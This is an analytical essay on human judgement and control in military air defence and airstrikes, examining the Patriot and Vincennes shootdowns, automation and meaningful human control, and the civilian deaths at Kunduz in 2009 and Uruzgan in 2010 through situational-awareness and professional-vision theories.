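Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety and human error, objected to this kind of explanation in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They think a good explanation breaks an event into things that researchers can observe. They argue that "loss of situational awareness" and "complacency" only replace one broad label with another. An investigator learns that a crew shot down a friendly aircraft, infers that the crew had lost situational awareness, and then gives that loss as the reason for the shootdown. No evidence could count against such an explanation, because every mistake would confirm it.

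Dekker has also complained that investigators judge what people knew against what everyone learned afterwards. The Tornado case supports his complaint. The Patriot crew were aware of the symbol, its course and the missing IFF reply. They did not know that a Tornado was returning to base, and it is odd to say that they lost awareness of something nobody had told them.

The objection also applies to some critics of automation. Bode and Watts attribute the Patriot crews' behaviour partly to over-trust, or complacency, which they define with a quotation as a state marked by "a low level of suspicion". This is close to restating the fact that the crews did not question the software. It is more informative that instructors had taught the crews to trust it and that the crews had a minute to decide.

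Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist, had by then proposed a larger unit of analysis. For *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he watched sailors navigate a US Navy ship close to shore. Every few minutes, sailors on each side of the ship took bearings on landmarks and reported them by telephone. A colleague wrote them in a log, and a plotter drew each bearing as a line on the chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position. No one person worked out the position, so Hutchins described the calculation as distributed over the people, their instruments and the chart. Three good bearings make a very small triangle on the chart, so the plotter could also recognize a mistake when the triangle was large.

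Neville Stanton, a British ergonomist, and his colleagues built a theory of distributed situational awareness on similar ideas in 2006, illustrating it with teams in a simulated operations room of a Royal Navy frigate. In their theory, situational awareness is the knowledge active for a task at a given moment anywhere in the system, whether people or devices hold it. Team members need compatible pictures of the situation rather than identical ones, and each piece of information has to reach whoever needs it in time. One part of the system can make up for a gap in another. Stanton and his colleagues would ask who or what held the information that the Tornado was friendly, and why it did not reach the battery.

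Endsley answered her critics in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015). She rejected the charge of circularity, replying that researchers measure situational awareness separately from performance, so a person can score well on awareness and still fail. Her levels also let investigators identify where awareness failed. In the 1990s, she and Debra Jones examined reports of aviation incidents and traced about three-quarters of the errors in situational awareness to perception, including cases in which pilots never had the information. She also disputed the idea of distributed awareness, arguing that a chart or a screen stores information but does not understand it. In her view, a team does well when each member has the understanding his or her job requires, and good displays and communication help provide it.

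Her reply to the charge of circularity works well for simulators, where researchers can blank the screens and question the operator. They could not do this with the lieutenant in Kuwait, and after a real accident investigators tend to infer the loss of awareness from the outcome, as Dekker and Hollnagel complain. The argument over whether a chart can be "aware" seems largely about words. Both sides can accept that the crew believed something false and that other people had the information to correct them. Suchman (2015), in *Situational Awareness*, is concerned instead with how talk of such awareness in American warfare goes together with keeping "our" bodies safe.

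### Two sets of remedies for the Tornado

An investigator who follows Endsley would start with the lieutenant's screen. The crew perceived a missile symbol, understood it as an attack and projected an impact within about a minute. Their comprehension and projection were reasonable given what they had perceived. The problem began with perception, because the software had already turned a speed, a height and a missing reply into a single symbol. This analysis suggests a display that shows how well an object fits its classification and what else it might be, training with false alarms, and a more active job for the operators between emergencies. The Defense Science Board recommended similar changes to the software, displays and training to involve operators more. According to Hawley, the Army now teaches trainees how to question the system's classifications.

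An analyst who follows Stanton or Hutchins would find out where the information that the Tornado was friendly failed to get through. The planners knew the Tornado's route but had not accounted for the Patriots' positions. The battery had no data link. The aircraft's IFF had failed, and nothing in the cockpit showed it. The remedies would include routes that avoid the batteries, a working link to headquarters, a warning light, and an IFF check after take-off. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended both the warning and the check.

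The two lists overlap. Endsley would also want the data link, since operators cannot perceive information that never reaches them, but her aim would be to improve their judgment. On the distributed account, a good remedy may not change the Patriot crew's understanding at all. If a controller had noticed after take-off that the Tornado was not answering IFF challenges and had sent it home by another route, the airmen would have lived even though the lieutenant knew nothing more.

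The distributed account suggests more useful remedies for the Tornado shootdown. A better screen might have made the crew doubtful, but it could not have shown them that a Tornado was coming. As one would expect from the idea of configuration, there is also little reason to think that another officer with the same training, the same screen and the same minute to decide would have held fire.

The F/A-18 shootdown is harder for the distributed account to explain. In Central Command's version, the batteries and the command centre were in contact, and their communication spread the mistake. Hutchins's navigators could catch errors because each bearing was a separate observation, but a network that sends the same false track to three places provides no such check. In Hawley's version, the tactical director needed to understand what "ready" would do in automatic mode, which Endsley's approach addresses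 directly.

The problem persisted after the Patriot reforms. On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that both aviators ejected safely. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that an investigation found the sailors on watch did not know which identification functions were working. Reports of faults had not reached the decision-makers clearly. Endsley could call this a failure of perception and comprehension, and Stanton a failure to pass on knowledge already held elsewhere on the ship. On either account, the sailors on watch needed to be told which of their displays they could rely on.

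### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Unlike the Patriot crews, who trusted incorrect information from their equipment, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread correct information when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. They were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz at the time. The shootdown killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked it correctly but could not identify its type. The crew decided it was an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending, although the system showed it climbing. They sent warnings and took the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility. The captain decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner first appeared on radar.

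Bode and Watts describe how routine automation may have contributed. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked up the old number would have found an aircraft losing height. The captain did not know about the change, and a senior officer who could have checked the altitude did not. The crew also had reason to be afraid. The year before, the captain of another American ship, the USS Stark, had held his fire against an Iraqi jet, whose missiles then killed 37 of his sailors. The Navy had loosened its rules of engagement afterwards.

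A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had the same radar data, but its captain did not fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft. That decision counts against any claim that the data made the mistake inevitable. It is weaker evidence that a better captain would have been enough to prevent the mistake, because the Sides did not have Aegis and the Vincennes was in the middle of a gun battle.

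Endsley's levels fit the Vincennes well, since the crew misperceived the aircraft's altitude and then misunderstood its purpose. The case fits poorly with any critique that expects people to defer to machines. Other writers have called it "under-trust", but Bode and Watts blame the complexity of human-machine interaction. That explanation can apply both to believing a machine that is wrong and to disbelieving one that is right, so it explains little unless it names a specific difficulty, such as the reused track number. The Navy looked for specific difficulties in seven years of research, which led to changes in the Aegis displays.

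### How a smaller human role became normal

Bode and Watts examine what armed forces came to accept over decades of using such systems. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range systems that protect ships and bases, 11 defend wider areas, and six intercept ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts chose the sample to cover the main producing countries and the period since the 1970s, and to include systems known for disasters as well as the Phalanx and Iron Dome, which campaigners had treated as unproblematic.

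For each system, Bode and Watts used public sources such as manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries' factsheets and press reports to trace which tasks the software had taken over through successive upgrades. Where they could, they recorded its response time and how many targets it can handle at once. Several of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds in automatic mode to engage a target after detecting it. Bode and Watts then studied the Patriot shootdowns and three airliner disasters in detail. In one of the airliner disasters, in January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed 176 people. Commanders had warned the crew to expect cruise missiles. The crew tried to get authorisation but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data.

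Bode and Watts conclude that operators have gradually moved from controlling these weapons to supervising them, and that their control over particular attacks is often "meaningless". They argue that decades of building and using the systems, rather than any treaty, made a small human role seem appropriate, and that this unspoken norm now undermines diplomats' attempts to agree on meaningful human control.

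Bode and Huelss (2022) set out the theory behind this in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*. They define norms as standards of what is appropriate and argue that these can grow out of repeated practice as well as formal deliberation. They give the example of armed drones: states never agreed on a new rule about targeted killing, but those that used drones for it came to see it as acceptable. In *Norms are what machines make of them*, Huelss reverses the usual sequence, in which states agree on what is right and practice follows. He thinks weapons technologies can influence what people see as normal, and that people then come to treat the normal as right.

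The best evidence for the norm comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that has reason to resist it because it wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2020 the Campaign wrote that systems such as the Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control, partly because a person could override them. American practice is also evidence for the norm. Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile-defence system uses lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. According to Hawley, developers and commanders say they meet the requirement even when human control is nominal, with little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

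Other evidence fits less well with the view that officials thought a minimal human role appropriate. After White's death, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence, and the Defense Science Board asked for more human oversight. But the Air Force's order moved the decision to a higher headquarters without giving operators more time or understanding. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had become little longer and that tests of new software still produced incidents like those of 2003.

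The catalogue cannot show whether armed forces regard such brief supervision as a norm or as a reluctant necessity. It records what the systems can do, often in their makers' words, but the rules under which crews use them are mostly secret, and the detailed cases are all failures. Armed forces may accept six seconds of supervision because they see no other way to stop a missile, without considering it a proper standard for anything else. Researchers would need to find out what officers and officials consider acceptable, and whether those who accept six seconds for shooting down a rocket would also accept it for an attack on people on the ground.

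## The Kunduz airstrike of 2009 and disagreement over one video feed

The Patriot crews had about a minute to interpret a symbol on a screen, but the German officers who ordered an airstrike near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, on 4 September 2009 had watched live video of two stolen fuel trucks for more than an hour in all. The American pilots who dropped the bombs were watching the same video and doubted that they were allowed to attack. In *Seeing and Unmaking Civilians in Afghanistan*, the legal scholar Wilke (2017) asks how trained officers could disagree so much about the same video. No software classified anyone that night, so a faulty algorithm cannot explain the disagreement.

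### Two trucks on a sandbank

Taliban fighters hijacked the trucks, which were carrying fuel for NATO forces, on the afternoon of 3 September. They killed one of the two drivers, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021). By early evening the trucks were stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from the German base. The fighters had villagers try to pull the trucks out with tractors. When that failed, they told people to bring containers and take the fuel to lighten the trucks.

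An informant told the base about the hijacking at around 8 p.m. The crew of an American B-1 bomber found the trucks shortly after midnight, and from then on the base's commander, Colonel Georg Klein, had both live video and the informant's reports by telephone. The interpreter had no security clearance and could not enter the command post, so a captain carried Klein's questions out to him and brought back the answers. In each of at least seven calls, the informant said that only insurgents were at the trucks.

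Wilke found no evidence that the informant could see the trucks himself, although his descriptions were vivid. The officers who dealt with him never discussed how he told an insurgent from a civilian. The geographer Derek Gregory adds in *Seeing like a military* (Geographical Imaginations, 2014) that apparently five intermediaries stood between the local source and Klein, and that the informant had the lowest rating at which officers could still act on his information.

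Klein had some reason to trust the informant, who had given reliable information a few days earlier. His account also matched the video, but only on the trucks, the fuel and the number of people, which nobody disputed. The B-1's cameras could reportedly pick out weapons, so there was also good evidence of armed men at the scene. But the video could not show that everyone there was a fighter. The infrared sensors on the aircraft that arrived later showed people only as black spots, so a fighter looked the same as a farmer with a jerrycan. Klein questioned the informant repeatedly, but he had no other source on whether everyone there was a fighter, which was the most important question.

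### What "troops in contact" gave Klein

The B-1 ran low on fuel and left at 12.48 a.m. A German sergeant asked the headquarters of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, for another aircraft. Headquarters told him it could provide one only if the base declared "troops in contact", meaning that ISAF soldiers were in contact with the enemy. Klein declared it at about 1 a.m., though he had no soldiers at the river. In *Neue Vorwürfe gegen deutschen Kommandeur*, the journalists Schmid and Zepelin cited NATO sources who said that the ISAF control centre asked Klein what kind of contact he had, and that he answered "Sichtkontakt", visual contact.

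Two American F-15E fighter-bombers arrived about ten minutes later. Without the emergency declaration, Klein would have needed clearance for a strike from ISAF headquarters in Kabul, and from a still higher NATO command if civilians were at risk. With troops supposedly in danger, he could order one himself. Wilke calls the emergency an "enabling fiction". Klein had lost his view of the river, and under the rules he could get it back only by declaring an emergency, which also gave him the power to bomb what he saw.

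### Professional vision

Charles Goodwin introduced the idea of professional vision in a 1994 article about archaeologists and a criminal trial. Archaeologists learn to see the trace of a vanished wooden post in a patch of discoloured soil. In Goodwin's terms, they code the soil by comparing it with a colour chart and highlight the patch by scratching a line around it with a trowel. They then draw it on a map that colleagues can check.

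The defendants at the trial were four Los Angeles police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating a motorist, Rodney King. Much of the public had seen the tape and thought it showed a plain assault. Here too, a member of a profession taught others what to see. An expert on police use of force, called by the defence, went through the tape in small steps and coded King's movements as aggression or compliance, so that the blows looked like responses to what King did. The jury convicted none of the officers.

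The German officers at Kunduz sorted people into "insurgents" and the "uninvolved". Klein later told a parliamentary committee that he had taken everyone near the trucks for insurgents. He counted only people farther away as the uninvolved, "whom others would call civilians". Under this scheme, a villager became involved by taking fuel, or even by standing and watching. The legal definition of a civilian is different, and Germany's Federal Prosecutor General, who investigated Klein, accepted that villagers who had helped to free the trucks or had come for fuel were civilians.

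Klein also relied on the hour, because he believed that at night during Ramadan only insurgents and their supporters would be outdoors. Habibe Erfan, a member of the regional government who investigated the deaths, answered that people get up before dawn in Ramadan to eat, and that poor families had gone out because there was free fuel. But two Afghan district managers told ISAF investigators much the same thing as Klein, and thanked them for the strike.

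The officers also had grounds for fear. Attacks on German troops had become more frequent since the spring, and there had been an intelligence warning of a plan to attack the base with vehicles full of explosives, so they saw the two tankers as possible bombs.

The pilots, by contrast, searched for friendly troops in danger and found none. They also asked what had happened to the drivers, who were undoubtedly civilians. In July General Stanley McChrystal, ISAF's American commander, had told his forces to limit air strikes to protect civilians, and air crews had learned to look for alternatives to dropping bombs. His directive also applied to the Germans, so different orders do not explain why the two groups differed. Wilke argues that they differed because the directive reached the Germans when they felt besieged and had resolved to fight back.

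The comparison is imperfect because the Germans also had the informant, and Gregory thinks that Klein and the pilots did not see quite the same picture. The German controller who spoke to the pilots had an older receiver and at first asked them to stay high. Both groups saw 50 to 70 people around two trucks. The pilots never said that these people were civilians, but the two groups disagreed about whether they were a threat that justified an attack. Some of this disagreement is to be expected between groups with different information. Professional vision is more useful for explaining what each group tried to find out. Klein kept asking the informant whether anyone uninvolved was present, but he had already decided that nobody beside the trucks could be uninvolved.

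### Three radio channels

The sociologist Scheffer's *Micro-politics by hesitation* is an ethnomethodological study of the pilots' doubts, based on the transcript of their radio traffic. Each F-15E carried a pilot and a weapons officer. The transcript covers one channel inside the leading aircraft, one between the two aircraft, and one between the leading pilot and the German controller.

At 1.11 a.m., when the leading pilot relayed that 50 to 70 people were at the target, his weapons officer swore. Scheffer treats this as a first hesitation, though he allows that it could have been excitement. Seven minutes later, over the river, the same officer said, "Dude we can't bomb that". The pilot raised the concern with the second aircraft, but as a point about the current rules of engagement. The second crew agreed at first, but a little later their pilot said that the controller might know more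 than they did, and that nobody could tell what such a large group would do next. He suggested a show of force, flying low to scatter the people, and then bombing the empty trucks.

When he spoke to the German controller, the leading pilot presented a flat "we can't" from inside the cockpit as a helpful suggestion, saying he was "just trying to offer you guys some options".

The controller never accepted the suggestion. When a pilot asked whether the target was the vehicles or the people, he said it was the people. At 1.39 he told the leading pilot, "negative I want you to strike directly". At 1.46 the pilot asked one last time whether the people were an imminent threat. The controller said yes, saying they would regroup after emptying the tankers and "probably" attack the base. The two bombs fell at 1.49.

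Scheffer uses the term "anti-object" for the case against the order that the crews built together while preparing to carry it out. They kept the bluntest parts of this case off the channel where it might have sounded like disobedience. The German parliamentary inquiry later examined only that channel, found no open criticism of the order, and ruled in the command's favour.

The pilots might have done more. They talked about seeking clearance from a higher headquarters, but did not get it before the controller told them the commander had approved the strike. Another aircraft, probably a drone with better cameras, was on its way. The trucks were stuck, but the controller had called them a "time-sensitive target", and nobody waited for the other aircraft. The pilots took their questions back to the command post, which could only repeat the claim they doubted. As in Central Command's version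 of the F/A-18 shootdown, repeating the claim increased confidence in it without adding evidence.

Nobody has published a recording of the conversation inside the command post, so no transcript shows whether a German officer hesitated there. The pilots' private remarks, including their swearing, are public. This difference in the available evidence may explain some of the contrast between cautious pilots and determined Germans.

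### Seventy people and 56 dead

The base reported its first casualty figure without sending anyone to the river. Officers assumed that 70 people had been present and that such bombs kill 80 per cent of those nearby:

70 × 0.80 = 56 dead.

The military report that Scheffer reproduces lists 56 insurgents killed, marked "confirmed", and 14 insurgents who fled to the north-east. Fourteen is what remains when 56 is subtracted from the 70 people whom the officers had classed as insurgents before the attack. The pilots may have seen people running, but the fire blocked much of their view, and it is hard to believe that anyone counted 14. The subtraction also doesn't show who the dead were. The report calls all 56 insurgents because the officers had already classed them that way.

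A German team reached the sandbank almost eleven hours after the strike and found no bodies. Villagers had carried away the dead, many of them burned beyond recognition, to bury them, but Klein took the absence of bodies as a sign that the insurgents had removed the traces. Later investigators worked from hospital visits, interviews and lists of names, and Wilke compares their results.

| Who counted | Killed | Civilians | Insurgents |
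|---|---|---|---|
| German base | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| ISAF's first inquiry | 125 | not given | at least 24 |
| Afghan government | 99 | 30 | 69 |
| UN mission | 109 | 74 | 35 |
| Amnesty International | 142 | 83 | not given |
| Habibe Erfan | 179 | 113 | not given |
| German parliamentary committee (majority) | about 50, including injured | few | many |

Erfan used school records to identify 25 or 26 of the dead as schoolchildren. She also found that 60 to 70 victims had held voter cards, which Taliban supporters were unlikely to have because the Taliban were boycotting the election. The committee's majority thought her too trusting, since relatives would not admit that a dead man had been a fighter. That is a fair concern about interviews, but it does not discredit the evidence from school records.

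The majority based its own figure partly on the video, which clearly showed about 50 people, and partly on the names that appeared on every list of victims, also about 50. The second method is badly biased toward a low count because it excludes any victim whom even one investigator missed, so each additional list can only lower the total. The German government itself paid 5,000 dollars each to the families of 91 dead, though the payments were voluntary.

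Wilke concludes that civilians "don't simply exist" and that ways of seeing produce them. Taken literally, this would weaken her own criticism. Two of the dead, the brothers Abdul Bayan and Nesarullah, were twelve and eight, and they were civilians before anyone filmed them. Her evidence supports a narrower claim, that whether officials treat and count someone as a civilian depends on the categories they use and on whose word they accept.

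### The video in court

The boys' father, Abdul Hanan, sought a prosecution and compensation in Germany. The Federal Prosecutor General closed the criminal case in April 2010, believing Klein's statement that he had expected no civilians. Under the German code, the strike could be a war crime only if he had expected them. The prosecutor considered breaches of ISAF's rules irrelevant to that question, and added that even if Klein should have foreseen several dozen civilian deaths, they would not have been out of proportion to the military gain.

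The compensation case went to a court in Bonn, which treated the aircraft's video as key evidence. *Undoing the Legal Capacities of a Military Object* (Kolanoski, 2018) examines the hearing, in which judges, lawyers and expert witnesses tried to establish what a "military viewer" would have made of the pictures. On the night of the strike, Klein had interpreted the pictures alongside telephone calls, radio questions and changing reports. The court considered them apart from that sequence, and by themselves they showed infrared dots.

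According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *High Altitude Legality*, which summarises a later article by Wilke, the court then accepted that civilians were not recognisable in the video and allowed Klein to assume that the people were combatants. But the dots in the video could not show that they were fighters either. Kolanoski argues that the court should have assessed how officers identified the target and whether they verified it. That would have made the single informant and the refused low pass central to the case. Germany's Federal Court of Justice finally rejected the claim in October 2016.

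Hanan also complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had not investigated the deaths properly. In February 2021 the court's Grand Chamber found unanimously that Germany had not violated the right to life, as Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021) documents. The judges held that Germany had been obliged to investigate, but they did not rule on whether Klein should have ordered the strike. Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) welcomes the clear finding of a duty to investigate but calls the conclusion that Germany had fulfilled it unconvincing.

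### What one officer's false report explains

Klein reported that his troops were in contact with the enemy when they were not. Without that report, the F-15Es would not have come and he would have had to persuade superiors who had just tightened the rules, so there would probably have been no bombing that night. ISAF's investigators concluded that he had reported contact to get the air support he wanted, and that one informant and a video feed were an inadequate basis for the decision to bomb. He also turned down a low pass that would have warned the villagers. In his favour, he chose smaller bombs than the pilots recommended and limited the strike to the sandbank.

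Unlike in the Tornado case, a different officer in charge might well have changed the outcome. Four airmen with similar images preferred to scatter the crowd, and another colonel could easily have let them. Klein's control was more than nominal, because he had time and, once he had made the declaration, real authority. The pilots were closer to having only nominal control, since they had to release the bombs but had little standing to dispute the claim that justified doing so.

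Klein's false report of enemy contact does not explain why he was wrong about who was in the crowd. An officer can lie about contact and still notice that a crowd is full of villagers. The others in the command post also testified that they had believed only insurgents were present. They had an interest in saying so, but if they were honest, several officers made the same mistake. The informant's word, the category of the "uninvolved" and the theory about Ramadan explain that mistake better than one man's dishonesty. The false report also does not explain the parliamentary majority's count two years later.

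ISAF suspended the German controller the next day, and the two pilots who dropped the bombs were demoted, but the German defence ministry stopped ISAF from suspending or demoting Klein.

ISAF could have removed one cause of the strike by allowing headquarters to send a surveillance aircraft without a declared emergency. Klein could then have kept watching the trucks without acquiring the authority to bomb them. Whether this would have saved the villagers depends on what he intended at 1 a.m. According to some reports, an intelligence officer beside him believed that four Taliban leaders from the coalition's kill-or-capture list were at the river. If Klein already meant to kill them, this change would not have stopped him from declaring an emergency.

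## The Uruzgan airstrike of 2010 and how a strike came to count as lawful

On 21 February 2010, less than six months after the Kunduz airstrike, two American helicopters destroyed three vehicles carrying civilians in Uruzgan province in central Afghanistan. A drone crew had watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours and helped convince a ground commander that they carried Taliban fighters. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US military inquiry, harshly criticized several of the people involved but found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement.

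The case is unusually well documented. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the military's transcript of the drone crew's conversations, which the Los Angeles Times obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The inquiry's 2,000 pages of interviews and records became public later. The geographer Derek Gregory has used them to reconstruct who knew what that night, and the sociologist Alexander Holder has used them to study how the people involved made the strike count as lawful.

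### Who was watching

Before dawn, helicopters landed 12 US Special Forces soldiers and about 50 Afghan police and soldiers near the village of Khod to search for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. The crew of an AC-130 gunship then noticed vehicles a few kilometres to the north. Elish (2018) recounts in *24/7* that the passengers included shopkeepers going for supplies, people seeking medical care and men hoping to find work in Iran. They were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together in the dark for safety. The gunship left at 5.34 a.m. because it was low on fuel, and a Predator drone was then the only aircraft watching the vehicles.

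Gregory's essay *Under Afghan Skies (3)* (Geographical Imaginations) makes it possible to set out what each group could see and whom it could contact.

| Who | What they could see | What they could hear or read | Whom they could contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator crew, Nevada | Live video, infrared until daylight | The air controller's radio, the screeners' typed messages | The air controller by radio, the screeners and Kandahar by chat |
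| Video screeners, Florida | The same video and a digital map | Chat messages | The drone crew and Kandahar, by chat only |
| Ground commander and his air controller, Khod | Neither the vehicles nor the video | Intercepted Taliban radio, the drone pilot's reports | Aircraft by radio, Kandahar by satellite |
| Helicopter crews | No video, and the vehicles only on arrival | The air controller's radio | The air controller |
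| Special Forces command post, Kandahar | The same video on a large screen, and maps | Chat messages, reports from Khod | The drone crew and screeners by chat, Khod with difficulty |

The ground commander had the authority to order an attack, but a message from the screeners reached him only if the drone's mission coordinator read it out, the pilot chose to radio it to the air controller, and the controller passed it on. Officers at Kandahar could not easily call him, because his team probably kept its satellite radio off to save the batteries. They had to type a message to the drone crew in Nevada. The crew would then radio the air controller in Khod, who would ask the commander standing near him to turn on his phone.

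### How children became adolescents

At 5.36 a.m. the screeners typed that at least one child was beside one of the vehicles, and a minute later that the child was helping men load it. The drone's sensor operator, who controlled the camera, swore and asked where. He doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners should have written "possible child", and asked why they were so much quicker to report children than rifles.

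The screeners then reported two children, and the pilot told the air controller that there were two "possible" children. A non-commissioned officer later read the screeners' messages aloud to the inquiry. None contained the word "possible", although the officer maintained that every such report had been provisional. The pilot explained that he said "possible" whenever his crew were unsure. A few minutes after he passed on the report of children, the crew saw what looked like a scuffle in the back of a pickup. Without asking the screeners, the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields". The screeners had just written that a man had helped a child into one of the other vehicles. Gregory thinks it is impossible to know whether the crew and the screeners were describing the same event.

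Two hours later the vehicles had stopped for repairs, and the pilot passed on the screeners' new count of 21 "military-aged males", no women and two possible children. The air controller asked whether he meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator suggested they were about 12, "more towards adolescents or teens", and the pilot radioed that the crew was thinking of early teens. The screeners agreed to "adolescents" and then reduced the number from two to one. The controller answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was "just as dangerous".

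All this took about two minutes. Nothing had changed on the ground, but the people in Khod no longer thought they had to account for children. The controller had some basis for believing that a teenager could be dangerous. The ground commander told the inquiry that boys as young as 12 fought in the Afghan forces alongside his own men, and the controller said that the Taliban used young fighters too. But what they knew about some Afghan boys was not evidence about the boy by the car. The phrase "military-aged male" worked in a similar way for the adults. It was not in the rules of engagement, and McHale recommended banning it because it had "come to presume hostility".

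### Driving away from the troops

After stopping to pray at about 6.20 a.m., the travellers turned away from Khod and drove west. At 7.08 the air controller said that they were either trying to circle round and attack his team from another side or avoiding a fight, but he did not mention that they might be on an ordinary journey.

The chief screener was following the route on a digital map. She wrote to the drone crew that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then, more urgently, that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking" (blue forces are friendly troops). The mission coordinator replied that some American jets had spooked them. But at 6.40, before the jets flew over, the sensor operator had already described the vehicles as heading roughly west. The pilot never passed on the screener's assessment. He told the inquiry that keeping open the possibility of flanking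 was the "most conservative call", meaning the safest one for the troops.

By about 8 a.m. the vehicles were 12.8 kilometres from Khod in a straight line. The ground commander believed they could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, which would have meant driving at 38 to 51 kilometres an hour even on a straight road. For much of the night they had rarely exceeded 16 kilometres an hour. An officer at Kandahar guessed they would take 35 to 45 minutes, and one of the helicopter pilots guessed about three hours. When one of McHale's team asked the air controller whether the travellers could have done anything to prevent the attack, he said they could have "travelled north".

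The helicopter crews took off believing that a small team was about to be overrun. The ground commander had asked Kandahar to declare an "AirTIC", an informal Special Forces practice for bringing aircraft closer in case of a fight. By the time the request reached the helicopter base, it had become a "TIC" (troops in contact), the same declaration that Colonel Klein had made at Kunduz. One of the helicopter crews' radio messages mentioned trucks "with heavy weapons", although the drone crew had found none.

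### Advice that did not reach Khod

Officers at Kandahar could see the video all night, but the man in charge of the night shift, who had been in the post for three weeks, saw no need to wake his three senior officers. The captain who relieved him at 7.35 noticed that the vehicles were moving away from Khod and fetched the unit's lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan.

Cowan advised that the grounds for an airstrike were insufficient. The vehicles were getting farther away, and he saw nothing in the video to indicate a hostile act or hostile intent. He thought the picture was so poor that anyone the screeners could recognise as a child must be fairly young. He recommended a show of force. The commander at Kandahar, Lieutenant Colonel Brian Petit, accepted another unit's offer to send helicopters to stop the vehicles, without firing if possible, and search them.

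The ground commander knew nothing of this plan. He had new reports that two groups of fighters were trying to join up, and he decided that the vehicles were completing an encirclement of his team. He later insisted that he had told Kandahar between 8.20 and 8.30 that he was about to clear his helicopters to attack. The captain on duty there insisted that he would have stopped the attack if he had received such a message. The inquiry could not check these accounts because the reports available to it ended before 7 a.m.

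The helicopters attacked at about 8.45. Their crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing and realised women were among the passengers.

The number of people killed remains unsettled. U.S. Forces Afghanistan reported up to 23 killed and 12 injured in *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Elders from the victims' villages also counted 23 dead, including boys of three and four, according to interviews that Elish cites. Yet she gives the official count as 16 men, and Holder writes that the military's investigators identified only 15 or 16 dead. Most early press reports put the number at 27. In *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, Gregory notes that the US Army made 23 compensation payments to families of the dead. The payments favour the figure of 23, though an army can pay a family without having confirmed a death.

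### Whom the inquiry faulted

McHale named four causes: ineffective command posts, the actions of the Predator crew, the ground commander's decision to attack, and ill-defined terminology. He used his harshest language for the crew, calling their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He wrote that they had wanted to use their weapons and had let this bias their assessments. The Associated Press then ran a report headlined *Drone crew from Creech Air Force Base blamed for Afghan civilian deaths*.

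McHale also strongly criticized the command posts at Kandahar and Bagram. They had failed to give the ground commander any analysis of what they could see and then waited 12 hours to report the likely civilian deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). McHale praised the ground commander's "tactical patience" but concluded that the commander had too much to do and too little support. General McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior officers.

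McHale, an Army general, had criticised an Air Force crew, and the US Air Force (2010) responded with a statement that also stressed failures among ground forces and command centres. Its own investigator, Brigadier General Robert Otto, agreed with McHale about the sequence of events but thought McHale had overstated the crew's importance. Otto argued that the pilot had correctly reported the vehicles' position and direction and had left the ground commander to decide whether they were flanking. But the commander made that decision without knowing that the chief screener had ruled flanking out.

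### How the strike became lawful

Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, asks how the people involved in the strike used the rules while they were still deciding what the facts were. Most people who ask whether a strike was lawful compare the facts with the rules afterwards. Holder's approach applies ethnomethodology to law. The researcher reads a transcript in order and asks what each remark accomplished when someone made it, without using later knowledge to correct the speakers. Documents that an organisation produces afterwards are also evidence of what its members considered too normal to mention. Harold Garfinkel called conduct "accountable" when others can observe and report it as conduct of a certain kind, which in Holder's case was a lawful attack. Holder borrows a phrase from the sociologist Egon Bittner, who wrote of people "finding in the rule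 the means for doing whatever needs to be done".

The rules of engagement allowed the troops to attack people who showed "hostile intent", defined as the threat of an imminent use of force. Since 2005, the rules had also specified that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". The troops also needed "positive identification", a reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military one.

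Holder begins with the air controller's remark at 4.54 a.m., before the Predator arrived, that "those vehicles are bad" and that his side would "have to work on trying to get enough to engage". In Holder's reading, the controller had already decided who the passengers were and now needed to assemble the grounds for attacking them. This meant finding weapons, dealing with the presence of any women or children, and describing the vehicles' movements as tactical.

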